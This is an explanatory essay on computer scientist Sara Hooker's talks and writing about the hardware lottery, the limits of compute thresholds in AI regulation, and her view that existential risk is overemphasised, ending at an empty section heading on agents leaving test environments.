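# Sara Hooker's podcasts, talks and panels on AI risk and governance

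## Who is Sara Hooker, and what is the hardware lottery?

Sara Hooker is a computer scientist and the chief executive of Adaption Labs, a San Francisco company trying to build AI models that adapt to new tasks without costly retraining. Since 2020 she has been a frequent guest on podcasts and panels about the direction of AI research and how governments should regulate it. She argues that hardware influences the direction of research, that the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger, that policy debate focuses too much on the risk of human extinction, and that AI serves too few of the world's languages. The hardware argument is the oldest and dates from a 2020 essay.

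Hooker joined Google in 2017 and spent five years as a research scientist at Google Brain, a deep-learning group that is now part of Google DeepMind. In 2022 she moved to Cohere, a Toronto AI company, to lead its research lab, Cohere For AI (later Cohere Labs). There she championed Aya, a project to build models for languages that the leading systems served badly. According to BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup*, she announced her departure in the summer of 2025 and stayed through September. She then founded Adaption Labs with Sudip Roy, who had directed Cohere's work on inference, which means running a trained model to answer queries. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* that the company had raised that amount.

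These jobs gave Hooker a stake in the subjects she talks about. Cohere sells language models to companies and governments, so the AI regulation she criticised in 2024 concerned her employer's business. Adaption is, in Kahn's words, "a significant bet against the prevailing AI industry wisdom" that bigger models and more data are the way forward, and it stands to gain if Hooker persuades people that this wisdom is wrong. Some of her hosts had interests too. In the notes to Scarfe's *Sara Hooker* (2024), an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, the makers disclose that it was the third video in a partnership with Cohere, but say that nobody told them what to say and that they cut nothing. Hooker's hardware argument is harder to attribute to self-interest, because she made it while working at Google and Google's own AI chips are among those she faults for being too narrow.

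The written records of Hooker's appearances vary in detail. Carnegie Council's *Responsible AI & the Ethical Trade-offs of Large Models, with Sara Hooker* (31 July 2024) is a complete transcript of an hour-long podcast interview with Anja Kaspersen. *The changing space of optimization* is the slide deck for Hooker's 2025 lecture at a machine-learning summer school in Lisbon. LightOn's *The Hardware Lottery* summarises a December 2020 talk that is also on video. LightOn hosted the talk and was then selling processors that calculate with light, so it had a commercial interest in the theme. The other podcast interviews have episode notes instead of transcripts, and these give the topics discussed but not Hooker's wording: The Gradient's *Sara Hooker* (14 July 2022), Machine Learning Street Talk's *Sara Hooker* (2020) and *#92* (2022), and the Cohere-partnered episode of 18 July 2024.

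### Some terms

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that FLOPS, with a capital S, instead measures speed in operations per second.

Most of the arithmetic in today's models is matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third. If each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the usual method takes a billion multiplications and nearly a billion additions, or about 2 billion FLOPs. Training a large model repeats such steps many times. A compute threshold is a legal rule that places extra duties on models trained with more than a set number of FLOPs. In 2023 the US government set one at 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros.

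Scaling means improving models by adding data, compute and parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. In this debate, existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

### How a research idea wins

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase to describe when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers can change an algorithm cheaply, but by the figures Hooker cites, a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. So they test their ideas on the chips they have. An idea whose arithmetic suits those chips runs fast, and its inventors can try many versions of it, including large ones. If the arithmetic suits the chips badly, the program runs slowly or runs out of memory,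 and people conclude that the idea was no good.

Chipmakers then design for models that have already proved their commercial worth, because a chip makes economic sense only if its use will last more than about three years. In practice they make matrix multiplication faster. Each round of chips makes the favoured idea cheaper to run and puts researchers who want to try something else at a greater disadvantage.

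This was less of a problem for most of the history of computing. Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, held for so long that general-purpose chips would soon overtake any specialised one, so manufacturers had little reason to specialise. Those automatic gains have now faded, which gives manufacturers a reason to specialise, and Hooker's worry is mostly about this newer period.

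Her modern example is the capsule network, a 2017 design for image recognition meant to cope better with rotated objects and with the way parts make up a whole. In 2019 Barham and Isard described the difficulty of training one on specialised chips. Its unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, but performance fell sharply on chips that manufacturers had tuned for matrix multiplication. This is good evidence that unconventional designs are harder to train on specialised hardware, but it doesn't show that capsule networks were a better design, a question Hooker explicitly leaves open.

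### The decades that neural networks lost

Hooker's best example in the Carnegie Council interview is the neural network, which learns from examples by adjusting the strength of many internal connections. Researchers had most of the necessary mathematics early. Hooker dates backpropagation, the method for working out how much to adjust each connection, to 1963, and says it was reinvented in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which suit images, appeared in 1982, and by 1989 researchers had trained them with backpropagation. Neural networks gained wide acceptance about three decades after researchers began putting these methods together.

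Meanwhile, most of the field worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge and rules by hand. LISP and Prolog, the popular languages of the time, worked well for logical rules but were clumsy for neural networks. Processors were a bigger obstacle to neural networks. A CPU runs instructions more or less in sequence and fetches data from memory through a single channel, which a network with many layers overwhelmed.

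In matrix multiplication, every entry in the result can be calculated at the same time, and the example above has a million entries. A chip with many simple units working in parallel will therefore finish long before a chip with a few sophisticated ones. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, have many simple units because drawing video game scenes uses the same sort of arithmetic. In the 2000s a few small research groups began to adapt GPUs for neural networks, and Hooker told Kaspersen that it was "pretty painful for about ten years". Then in 2012 convolutional networks running on GPUs succeeded so clearly that, as she put it, everyone switched overnight.

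The essay compares two teams that trained networks to recognise cats. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores, and a year later another team used two CPU cores and four GPUs. I find this comparison especially persuasive because the difference is hard to attribute to anything but the chips and the software written for them.

It is less certain how much of the delay hardware explains. Neural networks also needed examples to learn from, and ImageNet, the collection of more than a million labelled photographs behind the 2012 breakthrough, appeared only in 2009. Hooker allows for this by citing the "Anna Karenina principle", named after Tolstoy's remark about happy families, which holds that an idea fails if any one of the many things it needs is missing. On that reading, GPUs were necessary but not sufficient. Because neural networks did eventually succeed, their history shows that poor hardware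 can delay a good idea for decades, but not that it can stop one permanently.

### Who should pay for the alternatives

Kaspersen suggested to Hooker that the AI "race" was more of a lottery. Hooker answered that it was both, and that the race makes the lottery worse because competing companies all want chips for the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. She said no one with serious experience in machine learning expects the field to use transformers forever, yet the industry is "putting all the chips on one part of the table".

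Her remedy is for governments to reserve part of their resources for unfamiliar hardware, which private firms find too risky to fund. Her 2020 essay lists candidates: chips that compute with light, analog chips that calculate inside their own memory, neuromorphic chips modelled on nerve cells, biological hardware and quantum computers. Hardware made from new materials can take 10 to 20 years to arrive. Hooker mentions a $1.5 billion American programme and a $47 billion Chinese semiconductor fund, both announced in 2018, and thinks even this scale of investment may be "woefully inadequate".

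The same essay contains some awkward precedents. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the Connection Machine, a highly parallel computer of 1985, and Japan's government backed a "fifth generation" computer project in the same decade. Both departed boldly from ordinary hardware, but their designers built them for logic programming, then the dominant approach to AI, and they served neural networks poorly. Public money had followed the prevailing approach, as private money does. Hooker draws a different lesson, that funding has to last, because the Connection Machine's maker went bankrupt after DARPA's funding ended. Both lessons seem right. Steady funding for a single government favourite would repeat the original mistake, so a programme of the kind she wants would have to spread its money over designs that most experts currently doubt.

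Funding an alternative to proven chips would also be hard to justify. Hooker wrote in 2020 that researchers rarely discuss how hardware determines which ideas succeed because it is hard to "quantify the cost of being concerned". When Kaspersen asked what she meant, Hooker said the problem is the counterfactual. Someone who funds the proven chip can point to results, but someone who wants to fund a different one has to say which discoveries it would make possible. Nobody can, because the ideas that failed for lack of hardware left no results. She sees a similar difficulty in debates about long-term AI risk, where no one knows what probability to assign. Governments have sometimes paid for exploration anyway, she said, when a crisis created an urgent goal and scientists were free to choose how to meet it, as with Covid-19 vaccines and the race to the Moon.

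Some of the harm from the hardware lottery can be measured. In 2020 researchers had no cheap and easy way to run one algorithm on many types of chip and compare the results, and Hooker asked for tools that would do this, along with programming languages that carry over from one chip to another. Better tools would show how badly a known idea fits a known chip, though they could not count the ideas that people dropped early or never tried. Hooker also kept returning to the gap between machine-learning researchers and hardware architects. Charrington lists a common language for the two professions among the topics of their conversation in *Multilingual LLMs and the Values Divide in AI with Sara Hooker*.

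### Luck or merit?

If the losses are invisible, it is fair to ask whether they exist. The hosts of the 2020 Machine Learning Street Talk episode wondered whether the hardware lottery just describes all innovation, since every invention has to wait for the technologies it depends on. To a degree it does, and Babbage's unbuilt computer of the 1830s, another of Hooker's examples, could illustrate either idea. But Hooker also argues that the industry is now developing those technologies in one direction, and that the further it goes, the more expensive it becomes to change course.

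A more serious challenge comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from the results of their own actions. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it eventually beats one that depends on human expertise. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* recounts the standard example of chess, where brute-force search on specialised hardware beat programs built around chess knowledge. If Sutton is right, neural networks succeeded on merit rather than luck, because they turn more computation into better results, and chipmakers had good reason to follow them.

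Hooker concedes much of this. She wrote in 2020 that hardware was "catching up to the present state of machine learning research", and that specialised chips are a sensible bet for anyone who expects future breakthroughs to come from neural networks with ever more data and compute. In 2024 she told Kaspersen that making models bigger had turned out to be very important for language. But she disputes the assumption that this will continue. In the essay she compares two versions of Inception, an image-recognition network. The later one had nearly twice the parameters (41.1 million against 21.8 million) but scored only 80%, up from 78.8%. She also cites the brain, which runs on about the power of an electric shaver, learns from far fewer labelled examples, and keeps its old skills while acquiring new ones.

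By 2025 she was putting the question "Is Sutton right?" on a slide. Her answer in her Lisbon lecture was partly sociological. She said labs favour scaling because its gains are predictable and fit a company's quarterly planning. She added that the link between a model's size and its ability to handle new cases is still poorly understood, and that the next breakthrough may well need a different combination of hardware, software and algorithm.

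The Inception comparison has become a poor guide to scaling in general, because it covers only one family of image models and most of the large gains from scaling language models, which Hooker acknowledges, came later. The brain proves that a far more efficient learner is possible, but not that anyone knows how to build one. Hooker's history also shows a gap in Sutton's argument. Backpropagation was a general method that could use a lot of computation, yet it remained marginal through the 1990s because the available computation was of the wrong kind. The two accounts are perhaps best read together, since Sutton's explains why neural networks won and Hooker's explains why it took so long.

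### Have designs and chips become more varied?

Hooker's warning implies that research will tend to concentrate on whatever chips do well. In 2025 and 2026, there were signs that model design was becoming less concentrated. New Electronics' *A Bitter Lesson* predicted that brute-force scaling would give way to experiments with new architectures, and that this would cause problems for designers of specialised chips. Kahn describes new labs pursuing models that learn continuously. They include Core Automation, founded by former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, and Ineffable Intelligence, a lab focused on reinforcement learning that David Silver left Google DeepMind to start. When Kahn wrote, these labs had plans and funding rounds but no results yet.

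There is less sign of change in hardware. Many companies make AI chips, but a new supplier adds little variety in Hooker's sense if its product speeds up the same matrix multiplications. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the industry could double down on transformers because the chips favour them, and neglect text diffusion, which repeatedly refines a whole passage instead of writing it word by word. The paper also makes a case for concentration, since progress can be very fast when everyone works on what current machines do well, as it was after 2012. Ideas can also influence which chips get made. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, to help create a market for it.

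Hooker's company, Adaption Labs, offers a test of her argument. Its methods depart from standard practice. One picks among small add-on models, called adapters, to suit each question, and another changes how the main model selects words. Neither alters the main model's parameters, and neither needs a new kind of chip. "My cofounder makes GPUs go extremely fast," Hooker told Kahn. A believer in the hardware lottery would say that even Hooker has to work within the limits of existing hardware. A sceptic would say that GPUs have proved flexible enough for researchers to pursue new ideas. A design that clearly beat the transformer on unusual hardware but failed on GPUs would do much to settle the question, but Hooker has not claimed to have found one.

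## Why does Hooker doubt that compute thresholds track risk?

Hooker's doubts about scale led her into AI policy in July 2024. Hooker (2024) wrote in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds "as currently implemented are shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate ...". She discussed thresholds that month on Machine Learning Street Talk and on the security podcast Safe Mode, in CyberScoop's *Sara Hooker on compute thresholds for AI; CrowdStrike breaks the internet*. On 5 August she discussed the limits of scaling in episode *#8* (2024) of the podcast Scaling Theory. She returned to thresholds in a keynote at the University of Toronto on 29 May 2025, which the student newspaper The Varsity reported on that September.

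The full title of the Machine Learning Street Talk episode, *Sara Hooker*, refers to a "US AI Act", but there was no such law. The episode's reference list shows that the makers meant President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

### How the thresholds work

A developer can estimate how many FLOPs a training run will take before there is a model to test. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore describes a threshold as a "regulatory trigger" that identifies which models deserve a closer look.

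Under the 2023 order, a developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government and report how it protected the model's parameters from theft. It also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

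*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) converts these numbers into money. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 2.9 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 35 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $70 million, and reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 costs a tenth as much.

California and New York still use the American threshold of 10^26 operations, although the order that set it is no longer in force. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law took effect in January 2026, and an Illinois law will follow in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report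 Disasters* (2026). California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states would accept equivalent federal standards for some of their requirements.

### More compute, less and less improvement

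In Toronto, Hooker said that doubling a model's compute improves performance by "a measly two percentage points." The Varsity does not name the test she had in mind, but under scaling laws, each doubling also brings a small gain. These formulas usually treat loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a power of compute. With an exponent of −0.05, roughly what OpenAI researchers published in 2020, doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, a reduction of 3.4%. Reducing the loss by 29% takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the compute.

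Small gains per doubling can still add up to fast progress if compute doubles quickly. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, or about two doublings a year, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024).

Hooker's other evidence is that small models increasingly outperform larger ones. She followed the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and recorded the best daily score among those with up to 13 billion parameters. Over two years the average of these scores rose from 38.59% to 77.15%, and more and more large models scored below the best small one. She says that Meta's Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters) easily outperforms Falcon 180B (180 billion), from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, and that Cohere's own Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, which an international group of researchers released in 2022.

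A model's parameter count doesn't tell you how much compute went into training it, however. A standard approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The developers' published token counts give these results:

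| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| BLOOM 176B | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

The comparison between Llama and Falcon supports Hooker. Llama 3 8B did better with less than a fifth of the compute, so a regulator who ranked the two by FLOPs would have ranked the weaker model higher. Parameter counts can be a poor guide to compute. BLOOM has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but Meta used nearly twice as much compute to train Llama. Hooker gives only a parameter count for Aya 23 8B, so her comparison with BLOOM can't show which model took more compute. By the formula, a model of Aya's size would exceed BLOOM's training compute after about 8 trillion tokens.

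All three models in the table were also trained with well under 10^25 FLOPs. They are good evidence that compute can rank ordinary models wrongly, but weaker evidence about the largest models, which are the ones the laws cover.

### What the count leaves out

Hooker attributes much of the improvement in small models to better data and methods. Developers can remove duplicates and poor text from the training data, so a model learns more from each FLOP. They can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Once a model is trained, they can have it write out its reasoning, search documents or use software tools. They can also have it generate a hundred answers and pick the best, which takes a hundred times as much compute as generating one but adds nothing to the training compute.

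Hooker and her critics both cite an estimate that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOPs, half the EU threshold, would perform like one trained with 10^26.

Evidence from later models supports this part of the argument. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The two had roughly the same loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Compute can also be a misleading measure of safety, because training one of two identical models to refuse dangerous requests barely changes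 its FLOP count.

Setting a fixed threshold also requires knowing roughly where the danger starts, and Hooker says no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26. Scaling laws predict loss, but a lawmaker needs to know when a model will be able to help with, say, a cyberattack. Specific abilities often improve erratically as models grow, though programming improves fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute.

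The 2023 order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM used six times that much compute, yet Hooker saw no sign that it was much riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the training set.

Hooker accepts that size makes some harms worse. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data. But these problems appear in models far below the legal thresholds, and when she wrote, no deployed model had reached the American threshold. She concluded that governments were preparing for hypothetical future models while neglecting the ones people already used.

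### A threshold that moves

Hooker's main proposal is to replace the fixed number with a relative one. Each year, regulators would examine roughly the top 5% to 10% of models, much as the EU sets its poverty line at 60% of median income so that it rises with wages. They would rank models on an index that combines compute with general performance and tests for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. They would compare specialised models with others of their kind. This matters for multilingual models, which need extra compute for each language and could face more scrutiny simply for serving more people. (Hooker also wants companies to report which languages their models cover.)

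She also asks governments to name the risks they're worried about and define how to count FLOPs. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each input passes through only some parts of the network, but Hooker would count the compute used to train all the parts.

A moving threshold would give regulators a steady number of models to learn from. But a model's rank is also a poor guide to its danger. If every model released one year could help someone build a weapon, a top-tenth rule would still exempt nine out of ten of them. A fixed threshold is crude, but it lets developers plan. Under a moving one, they couldn't know before training whether the rule would apply, because that would depend on test results and on what competitors released.

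Some newer laws do part of what Hooker asked for. New York's law specifies its worst cases, such as a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by giving expert help with a weapon. California's law includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the compute total. Both laws still rely on a fixed compute threshold.

### The case for a crude filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, responded directly to Hooker in their own paper on thresholds. Heim had commented on a draft of her essay. They agree that compute is "only a crude proxy for model capabilities" and a cruder one for risk, but say it works well as a first filter. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check the figure without learning a company's secrets. Large training runs are also expensive, so a compute threshold mostly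 spares small firms. Tests of a model's abilities are more informative, but nobody can run them until the model exists. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what precautions to require.

They say that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. This criticism seems largely fair. The American order required developers to report on large models and did not ban them. Under the EU Act, a developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 on other grounds, including test results and number of users. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, the compute total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which narrows the distillation loophole. It is less clear whether the total includes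 the compute used to train the larger model that produced the data.

Hooker's objection holds only for dangerous models below the threshold. Later tests can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but a dangerous model below it may never face those tests. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this problem and leave some of it to other laws. They also accept that better algorithms will keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. This is a reason to lower the threshold over time, though doing so would bring in more small developers.

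Their advice to count only pretraining compute is now outdated. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and at most 14% in the large models they knew of. Reasoning models such as o3 have since shown that developers can add a lot of ability after pretraining. California's method of counting is better, though it still omits the compute a model uses to answer questions.

### Is scaling fading?

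Hooker later made a broader argument in the essay "On the slow death of scaling". *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) summarises the essay, which reuses the Llama and Aya comparisons and adds that leading labs now combine neural networks with older symbolic tools that run on ordinary processors. Dubach, who was following AI spending for his own investments, wrote that Hooker was either "early to a generational insight" or about to be "very publicly wrong".

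If the title means that AI progress is slowing, it is wrong. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of general capability grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The change came around April 2024, roughly when developers introduced reasoning models and began using more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

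The claim that compute alone doesn't explain progress has much better support. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this measure, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, so a lower number means better prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, differed little by this measure. He reaches a conclusion very close to Hooker's, that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work after pretraining, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception.

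Progress in pretraining then sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. The typical (geometric mean) chance that a model gave the correct token had been rising by about 2% a year, and began to rise at a rate of 17% a year. The data cover only 13 models and come from OpenAI's own code, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining has stopped producing gains.

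OpenAI's plots of loss against dates don't show that extra compute has become more effective. Raschka wants to see the same chart with training FLOPs instead of dates. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, both compute and better methods contributed.

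Experiments on small models support Hooker's emphasis on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of each year's public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. But the largest runs used 10^19 FLOPs, a millionth of the EU threshold, and results may differ at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements help little in small runs and a lot in big ones. A company may therefore need enormous compute to benefit from a clever method, which is a reason to keep tracking who has that compute.

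OpenAI's data also prompted Pachocki to propose a different kind of threshold. He suggests that labs agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Loss improves on FLOPs in one respect, because it reflects better data and algorithms as well as compute. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Hooker had raised much the same objection to counting training FLOPs.

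In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much this omission matters. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best downloadable models overall. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could also cheat, because a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinitely bad perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They support the limit anyway, preferably with independent auditors and alongside other restrictions.

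## Why does Hooker say existential risk gets too much attention?

A year before she wrote about compute thresholds, Hooker was arguing that the AI debate put too much weight on extinction. In the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. Hooker was not among the signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

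Hooker explained why on 26 June at The Logic Summit, a business conference in Toronto. One reason, she said, was that a speaker could recite the whole statement during a panel. Brownell reported in *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious discussion’ on AI risk* (2023) that Hooker wanted researchers to explain the risks and promise of present-day AI to policymakers, instead of producing "one-paragraph statements that are read on stages all over the world".

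The organisers kept the statement short to make such worries easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. According to Courthouse News, a single sentence could also unite scientists who disagreed about which risks were most likely and what to do about them. This supports part of Hooker's complaint, since the signatories could agree only because the sentence didn't commit them to a particular account of how AI might kill everyone. But they were raising an alarm, which they could do without proposing a policy.

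That month Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Hooker's employer, Cohere, similarly said that extinction fears distracted people from "real risks with this technology", as Fortune (2023) reported. Cohere sells language models, so it has an obvious interest in saying this, although several signatories also ran companies that sold them.

On 15 November 2023 Hooker made a more measured version of this argument on a panel that the World Economic Forum (2023) recorded and transcribed. She said anxiety about long-term risk "sometimes displaces conversations" about how people use today's models. She also argued that people need better ways to audit large models, whichever risks worry them most. The field hadn't even agreed on what red-teaming was, she said, and the term could mean a permanent team or a few friends in a Slack thread. Andrew Ng, a fellow panellist and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, called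 extinction "a huge distraction" and likened it to the fear that our radio waves will attract hostile aliens. Hooker tended to agree that people exaggerated some of the dangers, but she told Ng that models already in use carried enormous risks.

In her July 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, Hooker compared existential risk to earthquakes. Earthquake research is important, she said, but fewer people study earthquakes than work in core biology or medicine. She said some people should study existential risk too, but "we have really overfit certain types of risks". In machine learning, a model overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

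### Was Bletchley "all about existential risk"?

Hooker returned to the subject in Delhi on 20 February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026). She said the debate had become more precise since the first summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. She remembered Bletchley as "all about existential risk", with protests, hunger strikes and no accountability for predictions of when disaster would come. She said the conversation in 2026 was still "very messy", but people at least connected it to what AI does in the world.

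The official record is more mixed. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants considered misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability particularly pressing. But they also discussed election interference, crime, bias and inequality, and many wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same urgency. Britain and its partners announced an £80 million programme to support AI in Africa. The new AI Safety Institute was to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control.

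Hooker was right about the emphasis, but "all" was an overstatement. An official summary is unlikely to mention hunger strikes, so it can't confirm or rule out that part of her recollection. It gives some support to her complaint about precision, because it mostly lists categories of risk without describing who would cause the harm or how.

Hooker also asked for precision from people on her own side of the argument. She told the Delhi panel that wanting safety to be "everything to everyone" was imprecise, because every system involves trade-offs and someone will be left out. Her request that companies report which languages they cover follows from this.

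### What does AI add?

Hooker's argument can be summarized in three steps: set out a threat model, which is a specific account of who or what causes a harm and how it unfolds; ask what AI adds to what people could already do; and give most of the resources to the threats that still look serious. In the Carnegie Council interview, she worked through biological weapons and misinformation as examples.

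In 2024, Hooker thought AI added little to the risk of biological weapons, because language models offered roughly the same information as the internet and the real obstacles were access to laboratories, supplies and technical knowledge. She allowed that later models might become better than the internet at finding dangerous information, but said an attacker would still have to make it work in a laboratory.

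Technical knowledge differs from the other items on this list because a chatbot might well teach someone how to work in a laboratory, even though it can't supply one. Whether AI adds much therefore depends less on whether it can repeat a published recipe than on whether it can replace the expert who would tell a beginner what went wrong.

On written tests, AI models seem able to give the kind of help that someone making a biological weapon would need. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged roughly half that on questions in their own specialities. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution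 with its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company said it had proof that its model could give this help.

Laboratory evidence is more favourable to Hooker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers divided 153 novices into a group that could use large language models (LLMs) and a group that had only the internet. The main measure was how many completed three core laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). If LLMs had turned beginners into competent virologists, the group using them would have done much better than the other group.

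But the trial doesn't rule out a smaller effect. With only nine successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. There was also a hint of benefit in cell culture, one of the three tasks. Among participants who stayed for the full study, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded, against 40 of 64 without. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because dropouts can make randomly chosen groups less alike. The models also date from mid-2025, so the trial can't show what a novice could do with the much stronger ones of late 2026.

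Hooker's view of the bottleneck has therefore held up fairly well for the models she was talking about. Her claim that they only matched the internet, which made biological risk seem far-fetched, has held up less well.

### The same test for misinformation

Hooker's main concern in 2024 was misinformation. Models could write text that readers couldn't distinguish from a person's. She considered this a low risk on its own but a high one when combined with social media, where it is hard to trace a post's source.

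One proposed remedy is watermarking, in which a developer hides a signal in a model's output so that others can tell which model produced it. Hooker thought this might already catch a teenager who fakes a photo of someone they know and wouldn't think to remove the mark. But she said organised campaigns, which are the greater worry, could easily evade it.

But Hooker's own examples suggest that AI may not add much here. She described callers who tell voters that their polling place has moved, and pointed out that this trick needs no AI because it works through the caller's apparent authority. When Kaspersen mentioned Hinton's idea of exposing people to some disinformation so that they learn to recognise it, Hooker replied that people accept even bad examples from a source they trust. If the hard part is gaining trust and distribution, fluent text adds little, just as published biology adds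 little for someone without a laboratory.

Hooker answers that AI makes it easier for more people to take part. That is reasonable, but people who worry about AI and biological weapons say the same thing.

A better reason to treat the two cases differently is that misinformation happens every day, so researchers can study it, try a remedy and see whether it helps. An AI-assisted biological attack would be rare, but a single one could kill a great many people. Hooker's three steps leave out the size of the harm, so they will tend to favour frequent harms over catastrophic ones.

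### Agents that left their test environments

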